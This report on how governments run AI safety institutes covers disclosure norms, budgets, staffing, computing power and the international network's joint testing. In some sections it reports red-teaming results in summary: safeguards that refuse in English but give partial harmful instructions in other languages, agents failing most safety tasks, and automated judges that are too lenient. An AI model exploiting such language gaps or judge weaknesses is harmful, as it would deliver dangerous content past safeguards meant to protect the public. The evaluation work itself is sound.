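The Canadian AI Safety Institute wants evaluators to be as open as they safely can. It set out this view in July 2026 in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, the international network of national institutes. It says evaluators should at least disclose the purpose of a test, how they ran it, which version of the model they used, how uncertain the results are, and any conflicts of interest.

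The Canadian institute would hold back three kinds of material. Test questions about weapons or cyber-attacks may contain dangerous instructions. Details of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help other people do the same. Published test questions also stop being useful if developers train later models on them, so testers have to keep a large share secret. The developer can receive the details it needs to fix a fault, and trusted governments can receive more than the public. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls the paper "a case for maximum transparency".

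According to the AI Security Institute, members of the network agree that evaluations should be transparent and, where possible, repeatable. They have more room to disagree about particular results. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should withhold some categories of information even from other members, and decide on others case by case.

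The Canadian list deals mainly with secrets in the design of a test, whereas the secrets in METR's assessment belonged to the company and concerned how it does research. The paper doesn't say whether a company may hide such information, or who should decide when the company and the tester disagree. A national programme needs to settle both questions before it sends staff into a developer's offices, because otherwise the company will have set the terms by the time they have seen the evidence.

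Selective publication can mislead people even if every published report is honest. Charnock and colleagues mention that an agreement could let a developer withdraw before testers publish. If a company hosts ten reviews, six of them favourable, and withdraws from three of the unfavourable ones, the public sees six favourable reviews out of seven (86%) instead of six out of ten (60%). *Evaluation Cards* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators report any limits on publication and explain how they deal with the risk of unreported tests.

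*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a way to handle results that are too dangerous to publish. A small committee, including an independent safety reviewer from outside the study, would decide what to withhold. Its members would sign a public notice describing the kind of material withheld and giving a date for reviewing the decision. Anyone affected could challenge the restriction or argue that the committee wasn't independent enough.

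### Which remedies would work

The problems at the US centre and the redactions at Anthropic need different remedies. The US government controlled the centre's reports and could have published them. METR had agreed to let Anthropic redact its report, so a promise to publish by default would not have been enough to prevent the redactions.

| Remedy | Would it have helped the US centre? | Would it have helped METR at Anthropic? |
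|---|---|---|
| Legal footing | Yes, if the law required it to publish | Only if the law also gave testers a right to information |
| Fixed term for the director | Partly, by making a sudden dismissal harder | No |
| Publication by default | Yes, because officials would have to justify each missing report | Partly, by limiting redactions to agreed reasons |
| Limits on gifts and jobs | No | Slightly, by removing doubts about motives |
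| Outside review | Yes, if the reviewers could see unpublished results | Yes, if they could see the redacted evidence |

Setting up a programme in law gives it the most lasting protection, because ministers could not change its duties by issuing a statement. Legislation takes time, though, and a weak law could protect an institute's existence without protecting its right to publish. Fixed terms for directors may also achieve less in the United States than elsewhere. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that barred the president from dismissing the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau without cause, so a president may be able to remove the US centre's director before a fixed term ends.

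Limits on gifts still have to let companies give testers access to their models, because testers can't examine a model without it. A programme could accept the access and computing credits that a particular test requires, and refuse credits for its other work. It could take cash only through a common fund whose donors don't choose the projects, and limit each company's share. Small programmes need these limits most, because a single gift can be large relative to their budgets. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project was worth about three-quarters of the US centre's annual budget, but less than a tenth of the UK institute's.

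Outside review is the best answer to redactions. A few reviewers with security clearance, and no job or contract with the company, could read the full evidence and report publicly whether it supported the conclusion. Britain already has a model for this in Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which examines secret work by the intelligence agencies. AI reviewers would need more technical knowledge than most MPs have. A company could still refuse to let them in, but the public would then at least know that it had turned down a review that protected its secrets.

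Programmes should adopt publication by default first, because it is the easiest remedy. A programme could list each test when it begins, then publish either a summary or a signed reason for withholding it within, say, 60 days of the model's release. For sensitive tests, the first entry could give only the date and general subject. MPs or members of Congress could then see which reports were missing without waiting for an insider to tell them. The UK institute could start such a list without new legislation, and could make the list a condition of its next agreement with a developer.

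## Money, staff and computing power: who should do the research?

A promise to publish every test achieves little if a programme has too few people to run tests. The UK institute receives £66 million per financial year, while the US centre gets about $10 million. Programmes are limited by more than money, because specialists can earn more in industry and companies hold the most capable models. Governments also have to choose what kind of body should do the research.

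### How nine countries organise the work

| Country | Home of the programme | Who does the research |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Cabinet Office | Mostly its own staff, plus grant holders |
| US | NIST, the standards agency | Its own staff, with other agencies and companies |
| Canada | Innovation ministry | Grant holders chosen by CIFAR, and the National Research Council |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | University researchers at the Digital Trust Centre |
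| France | Prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | Existing agencies, which the national institute coordinates |
| India | The electronics and IT ministry's IndiaAI Mission | Partner universities and institutes around a small hub |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | A secretariat that works with several ministries |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Staff of the research institute |
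| Australia | Industry and science department | Staff in the department, with outside partners |

A team inside a ministry can take a finding to ministers the same day and ask the intelligence agencies for help. One such team, the AI Security Institute, has hired people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, universities and the national security services, a mix few universities could assemble. But ministers can reorganise such a team at short notice, as they did in July 2026.

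A research centre inside a standards agency benefits from the agency's reputation for neutral measurement when a company disputes a result, but it is also affected by cuts to the rest of the agency. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presents a request from the president that would raise the US centre's budget in fiscal 2027 but cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The centre could gain staff but have fewer NIST measurement scientists to consult.

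Canada separates the government office from the people who choose most of the grants. This gives ministers less opportunity to favour projects that suit them, but the office can't order a grant holder to stop other work and test a new model. Singapore's university centre has similar advantages for open research because it can recruit students and publish easily, but a campus is poorly suited to storing dangerous information, such as instructions for making a weapon.

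France set up its institute to coordinate existing bodies with relevant experts rather than build a new laboratory. These bodies include the cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory. This approach is cheap and quick to set up, but when an urgent job arrives, the coordinator has to persuade each agency to release its people. India's hub faces the same difficulty with its partners, and also has to make sure they use common methods so that their results are comparable. In return, it can draw on specialists in many languages and regions.

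The Japanese and South Korean programmes started inside larger technical bodies, which could supply offices, engineers and contracts from the first day. Australia's programme is closer to the original British design.

Which of these forms is best depends on the country. A government that can afford a hundred specialists and needs to run secret tests has good reason to employ them directly. One with strong agencies but little new money would do better to coordinate them, provided someone has the authority to reassign staff in an emergency.

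### The British and American budgets

In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the UK institute, for testing, research and technical standards. The effect on the annual budget depends on how long the money must last. It would add £40 million a year if spread over three years, bringing the annual total to £106 million, or £24 million a year if spread over five.

The American figures are harder to follow because Congress decides twice. An authorisation law sets up a programme and says how much Congress may give it, and a separate appropriations law provides the money. Several figures for the US centre were in circulation in 2026:

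| Decision or proposal | Money for the centre | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10m | Enacted |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $28m | Before Congress in June |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20m a year, 2027–2032 | Approved in committee |
| Amendment to that bill | $100m a year | Withdrawn |
| Separate House draft on AI | $300m over 2027–2029 | Draft only |

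The $10 million understates what the US government spends on measuring AI. Congress agreed to set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, of which the centre can have up to $10 million, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill*. That leaves at least $45 million for AI work elsewhere in the agency.

The president's increase would also fund work other than research on risk. Gates and Szakal put the centre's current budget at $11 million and say the extra $17 million would help speed up innovation and the adoption of American AI abroad. It would also pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats and for analysis of Chinese models. The slides don't show how much would go to each aim.

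### The House bill of June 2026

On 25 June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives voted 29–0 for a bill to put the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called his own figure of $20 million a year "insufficient". He offered an amendment for $100 million, because the centre would have too many responsibilities for the smaller sum, and then withdrew it. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed.

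Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also supported a higher figure but didn't want the amount to endanger the bill. By then the White House had asked for $28 million for 2027 alone, so the bill would authorise less than the president wanted to spend.

According to the House Science Committee, its members meanwhile passed three amendments by voice vote that added to the centre's work: standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models reach their answers, and assessments of trends in automated AI research. Another proposal would have added child safety assessments, but its sponsor withdrew it.

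The other dispute was about staff. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), in its 16 June text, would let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 scientists and engineers outside the normal federal rules and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary, roughly $290,000. The ordinary federal scale stops just below $200,000.

Fifteen salaries at the ceiling would cost about $4.4 million, or 22% of a $20 million budget, so the cap, rather than a lack of money, would stop the centre from hiring a sixteenth expert. Some limit may be justified, because special pay can cause resentment among colleagues and tempt managers to avoid the normal checks on hiring. But fifteen is very few for a body that would have to cover cyber-attacks, three or four kinds of weapon, foreign models and AI agents. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, but withdrew that amendment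 too, saying the right number wasn't yet clear.

The wording limits appointments "under this subsection", which also covers the centre's ordinary employees. A strict reader might therefore conclude that the centre could have only 15 staff in all, which can't be what the sponsor intended.

Two other clauses affect the centre's independence. The director could choose whether to publish an evaluation, so the bill would not have forced the release of the safety reports that Congress was asking about by August. Officials would also need a company's consent to publish information it had supplied, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company. These restrictions protect candour, as supporters of testing by consent want, but make the centre's findings harder to act on.

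The centre's legal authority would end five years after the bill became law. Congress could renew it, but the end date might discourage scientists with other job offers from joining.

The bill has not become law. In August, Modern Action, a service that tracks legislation, still listed the committee vote as the latest action on it. The separate House draft would provide more money, an average of $100 million a year, and authority to pay technical experts above normal government limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It is also more contentious, because it would override state AI laws.

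### Why specialists leave

In 2026 the UK institute lost some of its best-known researchers to Resolution, a new non-profit that does alignment research. Resolution's founders include Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, two members of the institute's alignment team. The other founders come from Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to AI. More people from both teams were due to join, and Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

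Resolution's money comes from Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the researchers need.

Few public programmes can compete with that. The full grant is worth about £119 million at the exchange rate Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* used for the British increase. That is almost exactly what the Treasury promised the whole UK institute in October, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, and equal to sixteen years of the US centre's budget.

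Resolution says it pays well above the usual university or non-profit salary but won't match the shares that frontier companies offer. Its founders passed up better-paid work at those companies. They wrote that staying outside would make it easier to speak loudly if they found only obstacles to alignment, and that the companies' safety research had narrowed to too few approaches. They explained less in their launch statement about why they would rather not work for a government.

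Scale is probably part of the answer. The founders wanted to raise $100–150 million at once, and possibly at least ten times as much later if automated research went well. The UK institute has to cover six risk domains, and to keep up it would have had to spend more than its normal annual budget on one research area.

The departures are a smaller loss to safety research than to the institute. The people who left are still working on the same problem, with more money, and they intend to publish openly by default after checking for results that could be misused. But the British government has lost people who could tell ministers whether to believe a company's safety claims. The alignment team also ran the Alignment Project, so its loss of staff may help to explain why the institute thought a similar programme unlikely in 2026.

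Leadership has also been unsettled. Adam Beaumont was the institute's interim director in the middle of the year, and two new directors signed the warning to the prime minister in November. The US centre lost two directors over the same period.

Higher pay would help but wouldn't be enough. A public programme can also offer influence over ministers and access to unreleased models and secret information, which some researchers value more than another £50,000. It loses that advantage if a company withholds its models or officials hold back the results. Governments could also make it easier for researchers to leave, for example through two-year secondments from universities with a right to return. A programme that expects staff to leave will train deputies and write down its methods, which reduces the risk that only a test's author can run it.

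### Staff or grant holders?

A programme's own staff are better placed than grant recipients to study a particular model, because they can start sooner. About seven months passed between the launch of the Alignment Project and its announcement of awards. At the rate the UK institute estimated in February, the hacking tasks that models can complete become about 2.8 times as long in that time. A grant to test today's best model would therefore start when that model was already out of date. The delay matters much less for a mathematician trying to prove that a training method is safe.

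Grants can be made faster. Coefficient Giving took six weeks from its first conversation with Resolution to confirming the grant. But it was negotiating with one applicant whose founders were well known, while the UK institute had to treat more than 800 applicants fairly. A government could copy part of the method by reserving, say, a tenth of its grant budget for quick decisions by two or three experts, and having an auditor check a sample of those decisions afterwards. Some of the quick grants would go to the experts' friends, which is a reason to keep the share small.

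Secrecy and access to models are also reasons to hire staff. The founders of Resolution expect some of the strongest models to stay out of general use for long periods, and they think companies may not share them with outsiders who lack good security. They note that a company may not be free to decide whether to share, as the American government's temporary ban on foreign testers had already shown.

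Securing one shared site costs much less than securing a site for each grant holder. Suppose it costs £500,000 a year to protect one site well enough to hold an unreleased model. Protecting separate sites for sixty grant holders would cost £30 million a year, more than the whole Alignment Project, while one shared site would cost £500,000 plus travel. Grant holders who need secret material should therefore work in the programme's building for a few months, and the others can use public models at their own institutions.

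It is less clear which arrangement gives researchers more independence, so having two funders with different interests is safer than relying on one, even a well-meaning one. A university professor can tell a newspaper that ministers are wrong, which a civil servant usually can't, but may still soften a funding application to suit whoever reads it. Resolution doesn't depend on ministers or on an AI company, but Coefficient Giving is its only funder so far. Resolution hopes that other donors will follow, including the OpenAI Foundation and people made rich by Anthropic's share sale, but their money would raise the same doubts as company gifts to a public programme.

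Grants bring in more ideas, because no institute of a hundred people could employ a specialist in every field that the Alignment Project reached. Nobody loses a permanent job when a grant-funded project fails, either. The founders of Resolution argue for putting researchers in one organisation instead. They think advances in one research area will solve problems in others, and that groups in separate organisations exchange ideas too slowly. If powerful AI arrives in three years, two groups that compare notes every six months will do so only six times, while colleagues who talk every week will have about 150 chances.

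Resolution tries to get both benefits by giving each research director considerable freedom over subjects, hiring and culture, while having them all report to Irving. This may work, but one misjudgement at the top of a large organisation can affect every team. A government shouldn't put its whole alignment budget into one such organisation, however distinguished its founders.

Large private grants also change what public money can usefully add. If philanthropists are already paying well-known theorists, another £10 million for the same people may mostly raise their salaries. The founders of Resolution admit that they could worsen the shortage of experienced researchers, and they don't plan to hire people who still need much training. A public programme could fund those people. Even a Canadian grant of C$165,000, small beside $160 million, can support a postdoctoral researcher whom Resolution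 would hire three years later.

| Work | Who should do it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before a model's release | Programme staff | Companies will admit few outsiders, and time is short |
| Research that needs weapons secrets | Programme staff and cleared visitors | Each extra site increases the risk of a leak |
| Laboratory trials with volunteers | Specialist contractors | A ministry has no need to own a virology laboratory |
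| Theory of alignment | Grant holders and non-profits | Nobody knows which field has the answer |
| Checks on the programme's own methods | Outsiders with no other grant from it | Staff are slow to see their own mistakes |

A programme that gives grants still needs some researchers of its own. Officials without technical knowledge can't tell an original proposal from a fashionable one, or notice when a grant holder's impressive result would disappear under a slightly different test.

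### What public computing power can and can't do

The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing power in the UK's AI Research Resource and supercomputing programme. That figure is the value of existing and planned machines shared by many British scientists, not money the institute can spend. Priority means that the institute's jobs can run before some of theirs.

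The United States has a broader scheme, the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students access to computers, data, models and software. *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the pilot has supported more than 800 projects since 2024, with more than 25 companies and non-profit organisations as partners. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation announced a centre to run the resource, under the San Diego Supercomputer Center and its counterpart in Texas.

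The day the House committee approved the bill on the US centre, it also voted 29–0 for a bill to put this resource into law. Obernolte, who sponsored both bills, feared that advanced research might otherwise happen only inside large companies. However, the resource serves every kind of AI research, so safety researchers compete for time on it with others, such as people modelling proteins.

Public computing facilities are well suited to work on open-weight models. Researchers can look at a model's internal activity, train it further, or plant a fault and test whether a colleague can find it. They can repeat an experiment twenty times, which few universities could afford at commercial prices. The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier in hacking ability, so the results are likely to be relevant to stronger systems, though researchers still need to check that they are.

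Training a frontier model is another matter. Isambard-AI in Bristol, one of the main British machines, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second in this kind of work. In practice training might use 40% of that. The whole machine would then manage

5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁸

operations per second, and would take about 53 days to reach 10²⁵, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A model needing ten times as much would occupy it for nearly 18 months, with every other scientist locked out. The newest frontier models are well past the EU's figure.

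It would rarely make sense for a public programme to attempt large training runs. Resolution plans none, even with its large grant. It wants graphics processors for small and medium experiments, and tokens so that AI models can help with the reasoning.

A public supercomputer can't reduce the cost of tokens for testing closed models. OpenAI runs GPT-6.2 Astra on its own servers, so testers must either pay OpenAI or accept free credits. At the median cost of $168 per run, a thousand runs on the Zero Energy network would cost about $168,000. A government that plans to test closed models should therefore budget for tokens separately. If it relies on free credits, the company being tested decides how many runs the testers can do.

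A company could in principle install its model on a public computer, but it would first want to know who else used the machine, who could enter the building and what would happen if somebody copied the model. A computer built for hundreds of visiting scientists is hard to secure well enough to satisfy the company, and restricting access would defeat its purpose. A small, separate system for secret work, alongside the large open one, would be more practical.

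Computing hardware also needs staff to adapt each experiment to the machine, decide whose work runs first and restart jobs that fail overnight. If researchers are waiting for help rather than for computing time, ten skilled engineers might add more to a programme than another thousand chips.

### What a small country could do with ten researchers

A small country that copied the British programme with ten researchers would have fewer than two for each of the UK institute's six risk domains, so all six teams would be weak. It should first do the work that foreign institutes have little reason to do.

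A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Estonian or Icelandic, because developers have had less material in those languages for training and testing their safeguards. Three researchers who speak the national language could find such gaps within weeks and report them to the developers.

They shouldn't write all their own tests, though. If each of the three needs a week to write and check a good task, they will have about 120 tasks after 40 working weeks. For a model that passes 60% of them, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 1,024 tasks, or more than eight years' work for the team. Translating an existing set and having native speakers check it is much faster, though the team should write some new tasks about local laws, institutions and slang.

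The country's own power grid, hospitals and payment systems are the other priority. Foreign testers can measure whether a model can break into a network, but they won't know if, for example, the national hospital still runs software from 2012. Three researchers could work with the operator of one such system to build a copy and test AI agents on it as attackers and defenders. They would need the containment rules that the British accident showed to be necessary, since a small institute could do as much damage on the open internet as a large one.

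| Researchers | Work | What ministers should have after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Test safeguards in the national language | A list of failures, and which ones developers repaired |
| 3 | Try agents on a copy of national infrastructure | Advice for operators, in order of urgency |
| 2 | Study one question in which local universities are strong | A first result that outsiders have tried to refute |
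| 1 | Run small grants and bring in visiting specialists | Five to ten projects, with reasons for each choice |
| 1 | Read foreign test results and company safety reports | Short briefings on what applies at home |

The last job may be the most valuable, though it sounds the least like research. When a developer says its new model is safe enough to use in hospitals, somebody in government has to know what to ask about the tests behind that claim.

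Such a team would not study biological weapons risks unless the country already had a secure laboratory and people who knew the subject. It also wouldn't train large models or repeat general benchmarks that others publish within days of a model's release. It might still rerun a test when a minister was about to make an expensive decision based on the result. Building the network for such a test would be expensive, but twelve runs on one like Zero Energy would use only about $2,000 worth of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median price.

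Ten researchers would cost £1.5 million a year, at £150,000 each including offices and pensions. Another £1 million would pay for about eleven grants the size of Canada's, and £500,000 would buy a lot of computing power. The total of £3 million is less than a twentieth of the UK institute's normal budget.

Losing people would be the greatest danger. If each researcher has a one-in-five chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all ten stay through the year is about 11%, and a team of three has a 49% chance of losing at least one member. Every task therefore needs two people who can do it, even if that means covering fewer subjects. The pair working on the university question could have joint posts, so the work can continue if one of them returns to teaching.

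A country that can't recruit ten such people on civil-service pay could put the team in a university, as Singapore did, and lend it one or two officials with security clearance. If it can find only four people, it should start with work on safeguards in its own language and have one person read other people's results.

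## What should be done nationally and what through the international network?

A country with four specialists has to rely on other governments' tests, and even the UK institute can't test every model in every language. Since November 2024, ten members have shared some of this work through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). They are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The Network can't order a member to run a test or accept another member's findings.

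According to the US Commerce Department's fact sheet on the network's founding, the members wanted to avoid duplicating one another's work. They agreed to cooperate on safety research, testing, the interpretation of test results, and sharing information with more countries. The United States was the network's first chair, and the UK is its coordinator for 2026. At the first meeting, in San Francisco, governments and private funders promised more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as faked images and voices.

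The US simultaneously announced a separate task force to test models for national security risks. Its members were all American agencies, so the most secret testing stayed outside the Network from the start.

### The change of name

The Network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it changed its name and narrowed its focus to the science of evaluation. The British and American governments explain this focus differently. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, shared ways of understanding AI are a means to build trust and "support confident adoption". NIST wrote in February 2026 that the US centre takes part in the Network to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would continue to advocate for American interests.

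These aims are compatible while members discuss how to calculate a margin of error. They could conflict if members used a shared method and found that a Chinese model had better safeguards than an American one. British officials could use that result to advise hospitals, but it would be awkward for an American centre whose focus areas include competition with China.

The members met in San Diego that December and agreed on general principles, including that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it and report how uncertain the results are. The members left open whether every evaluation should start from a scenario of harm, as the UK institute's cyber tests do.

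### Three joint tests

Members have published three joint exercises. In all of them, the main aim was to improve methods rather than to judge the models.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Unnamed open and closed models |
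| Tasks | School maths, reading, general knowledge | Safeguards in different languages, and cybersecurity | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking by AI agents |
| Languages | 14 in the general knowledge test | 10 | 9 in the fraud and leak tests |

In the pilot, three institutes gave the same model the same maths questions and got different scores. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports 96.4% for the American team, 94.8% for the British and 89.9% for Singapore. The American and British margins of error were about half a point, so chance could not explain the gap. When the teams compared their code and transcripts, they found they had set different limits on the length of answers and used different software to extract the final answer. After corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%. More than 60% of the mistakes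 Singapore had first counted against the model had come from the test.

On the reading test, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and refined their instructions, and it scored 82.7 out of 100. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. If a law had set a threshold of 80, the model would have been above it in the American test and below it in the British one, though neither team had made a mistake. Governments that want to rely on each other's results therefore have to agree on both the questions and how hard testers should try to raise the model's score.

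The second exercise examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate chapters on Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. A language model scored the replies, and people checked its scores.

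*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results of testing two models in ten languages. In Kiswahili the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points. Some replies carried a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions. The automated scorer disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese. Some of that may reflect disagreement among people, since Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* notes that reviewers found room for interpretation even within one language.

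The third exercise tested AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes two strands, one on fraud and leaks led by Singapore and one on cybersecurity led by the UK. For the first strand, the members assembled about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents passed only about 40% of the safety tasks in English. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, whereas chat models had reached about 99% in the earlier exercise. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that safeguards that work in conversation may fail when a model can act.

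The automated judges were also less reliable with agents. One disagreed with human reviewers in 23% of cases on average and the other in 28%, and in most languages they were too lenient. If all of the first judge's errors had been lenient, a true pass rate of 40% would have appeared as 63%.

In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office changed one setting at a time. Making the output more random hurt one model and barely affected the other. Faults in the test computers interfered with 13–40% of the tasks the models failed. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes.

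That last result was soon out of date, because GPT-6.2 Astra typically used far more tokens on Zero Energy in 2026. The UK institute had warned that more capable models might need a higher token limit, and it recommended trying several limits on a comparable model before a test. Members should share that procedure, because any limit they agreed on would probably be wrong for the next generation of models.

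### Who did the work

Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in the three exercises. The members leading an exercise always ran the models themselves. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, but there is no record that Canada or Kenya ran a model in any of the three. The United States helped lead the pilot, commented on the cybersecurity analysis in the second exercise, and does not appear among the participants in the third. The members with the closest ties to the developers have therefore not always done most of the shared work.

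Kenya's role grew after the second exercise, in which its staff assessed replies in Kiswahili. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which Singapore ran on its own platform with its own scoring rules. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best able to notice the errors had little control over the tools. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this caused the errors, and the Japanese result from the second exercise is a reason for caution about drawing that conclusion, because Japan was one of the leaders. Their records also can't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role.

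They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead part of the exercise. This need not be expensive. In one of the African projects they studied, the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI ran a speech-recognition study with about 20 hours on high-end processors and kept control of the design and results. India should also take part in tests of Telugu and Hindi. It has its own institute but isn't a member of the Network, although the Network planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026.

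### The guidance of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had just completed its first best-practice guidance when its members met in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests, and mostly covers tests of what a model can do. It builds on the US centre's draft guide to benchmarks and gives more detail on capability elicitation.

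Several recommendations address problems that arose in the joint exercises. Evaluators should compare an automated judge with human reviewers on a representative sample, record every setting, and do a small run before a large one. They should score all models by the same criteria, but may need to prompt them differently if the aim is to measure each model's best performance.

The guidance suggests using 70–80% of the test items to refine prompts and keeping 20–30% for the final score. On a small benchmark this leaves very little to measure with. If 25 of 100 items remain and a model passes 60% of them, the margin of error is

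1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 25) ≈ 0.19

or 19 percentage points. The guidance acknowledges that the number of items matters more than the percentages, so an evaluator with few items should refine prompts on another set.

The guidance leaves out more than it covers. It does not address attacks on safeguards, AI agents, assessment by human experts, propensities (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way) or uplift studies. It also does not explain how to build a test or interpret the results.

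Some of these gaps are understandable, because automated tests are the cheapest kind and a sensible place for a new evaluator to start, and AISI says members will next work on agents. This does not explain the gap on interpreting results, because common approaches to interpretation were among the four priorities of 2024. Two governments can agree that a model solved 12 networks out of 12 and still disagree about whether its developer should delay the release. Guidance on interpretation would bring them close to agreeing on policy, and the United States does not want an international body to make policy.

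Individual members have written their own papers on some of the open questions. Canada wrote about what evaluators should disclose, and Singapore about testing whole AI systems. France advised evaluators with few resources to start with light tests and to ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. Writing separately lets members make progress without negotiating every sentence, but each paper commits only the country that wrote it.

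So far, members can agree on how to run a test that contains no secrets and commits nobody to a decision. This agreement is useful because the pilot showed how easily even a careful institute can get a wrong result. But it offers little help to a minister who has to act on a test result.

### Full national programmes

One answer is for every country to keep the ability to do everything itself. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, wrote in August 2026 that governments don't want to depend on companies' claims or on classified American assessments. The temporary American ban on foreign testers in 2026 gave them reason to worry. A government with its own specialists could at least examine open-weight models during such a ban and judge whether an ally's reassurance made sense.

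The main obstacle is access to models, which institutes can't get just by hiring specialists. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star. The Network's eight other members outside the United States could not have tested it, however many specialists they employed. Developers would also struggle to support every institute. If ten institutes each needed two of a company's engineers for a week, every release would take 20 engineer-weeks of support, much of it for testing the same attacks.

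Some duplication is worth paying for. Suppose a team has a one-in-five chance of making a serious mistake in a test. The chance that every team makes one is

0.2ⁿ

for n independent teams, which is 4% for two teams and 0.8% for three. The tenth team adds almost nothing. Even three teams help less than this if they use the same faulty software, so the pilot was right to use two testing platforms.

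### Specialisation

Another answer is for each country to work on what it does best and share the results. CEPA reports that the UK institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, all of which were fixed before release. The fixes protected people everywhere, including in Kenya and Japan, whose governments had not paid for the test. The UK institute also published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, so governments without access to it could read an independent assessment.

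Secrecy is the main obstacle. The UK institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. A partner may learn that a model is dangerous but not how the testers know, and then has to decide whether to act without seeing the evidence. This would happen more often if the British and American institutes followed Thurnherr's advice to keep some information from other members. Four of the network's ten members, Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and have long-established ways to exchange secrets. The other six, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU, are outside the alliance.

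Specialisation also leaves a country exposed if a partner stops cooperating. A government that has given up cyber testing can't rebuild a team within a week if an ally withholds a report. Each member should therefore keep a few people who can repeat part of the work it leaves to others, and have them do so once or twice a year.

### A joint laboratory

Countries could also pool their money, as European governments did when they founded the physics laboratory CERN in the 1950s. If the ten members each paid £10 million a year, a joint laboratory would have £100 million, about 50% more than the UK institute's normal budget. It could give researchers from Nairobi and Seoul the same access and equipment, and no single government could suddenly cut its funding. Companies might also find it easier to deal with one well-protected site than with ten.

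But CERN's members own their accelerator and publish what they find with it. An AI laboratory would most need frontier models, which belong to companies that could refuse to supply them. The laboratory would also be subject to its host country's laws, and staff from ten governments couldn't all read one another's weapons research. If the secret work therefore stayed in national programmes, the laboratory would be left with open-weight models and general research, and a shared fund could pay for much of that without a new building.

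The British government has so far preferred looser cooperation. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, wanted to work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada to help shape a technology that the US and China dominate. She said the test of Mythos had made many governments keen to learn from the UK institute. Such a group could bargain together for access to models, which may help its members more than a joint building would.

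### Agreements between two countries

In May 2026 Britain and Australia signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent that usually has no legal force. According to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two countries have promised to share information on what frontier models can do and to conduct joint research, and they may exchange staff. The Australian institute was still being set up, so it probably had more to gain at first. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) adds that both countries will support the Network.

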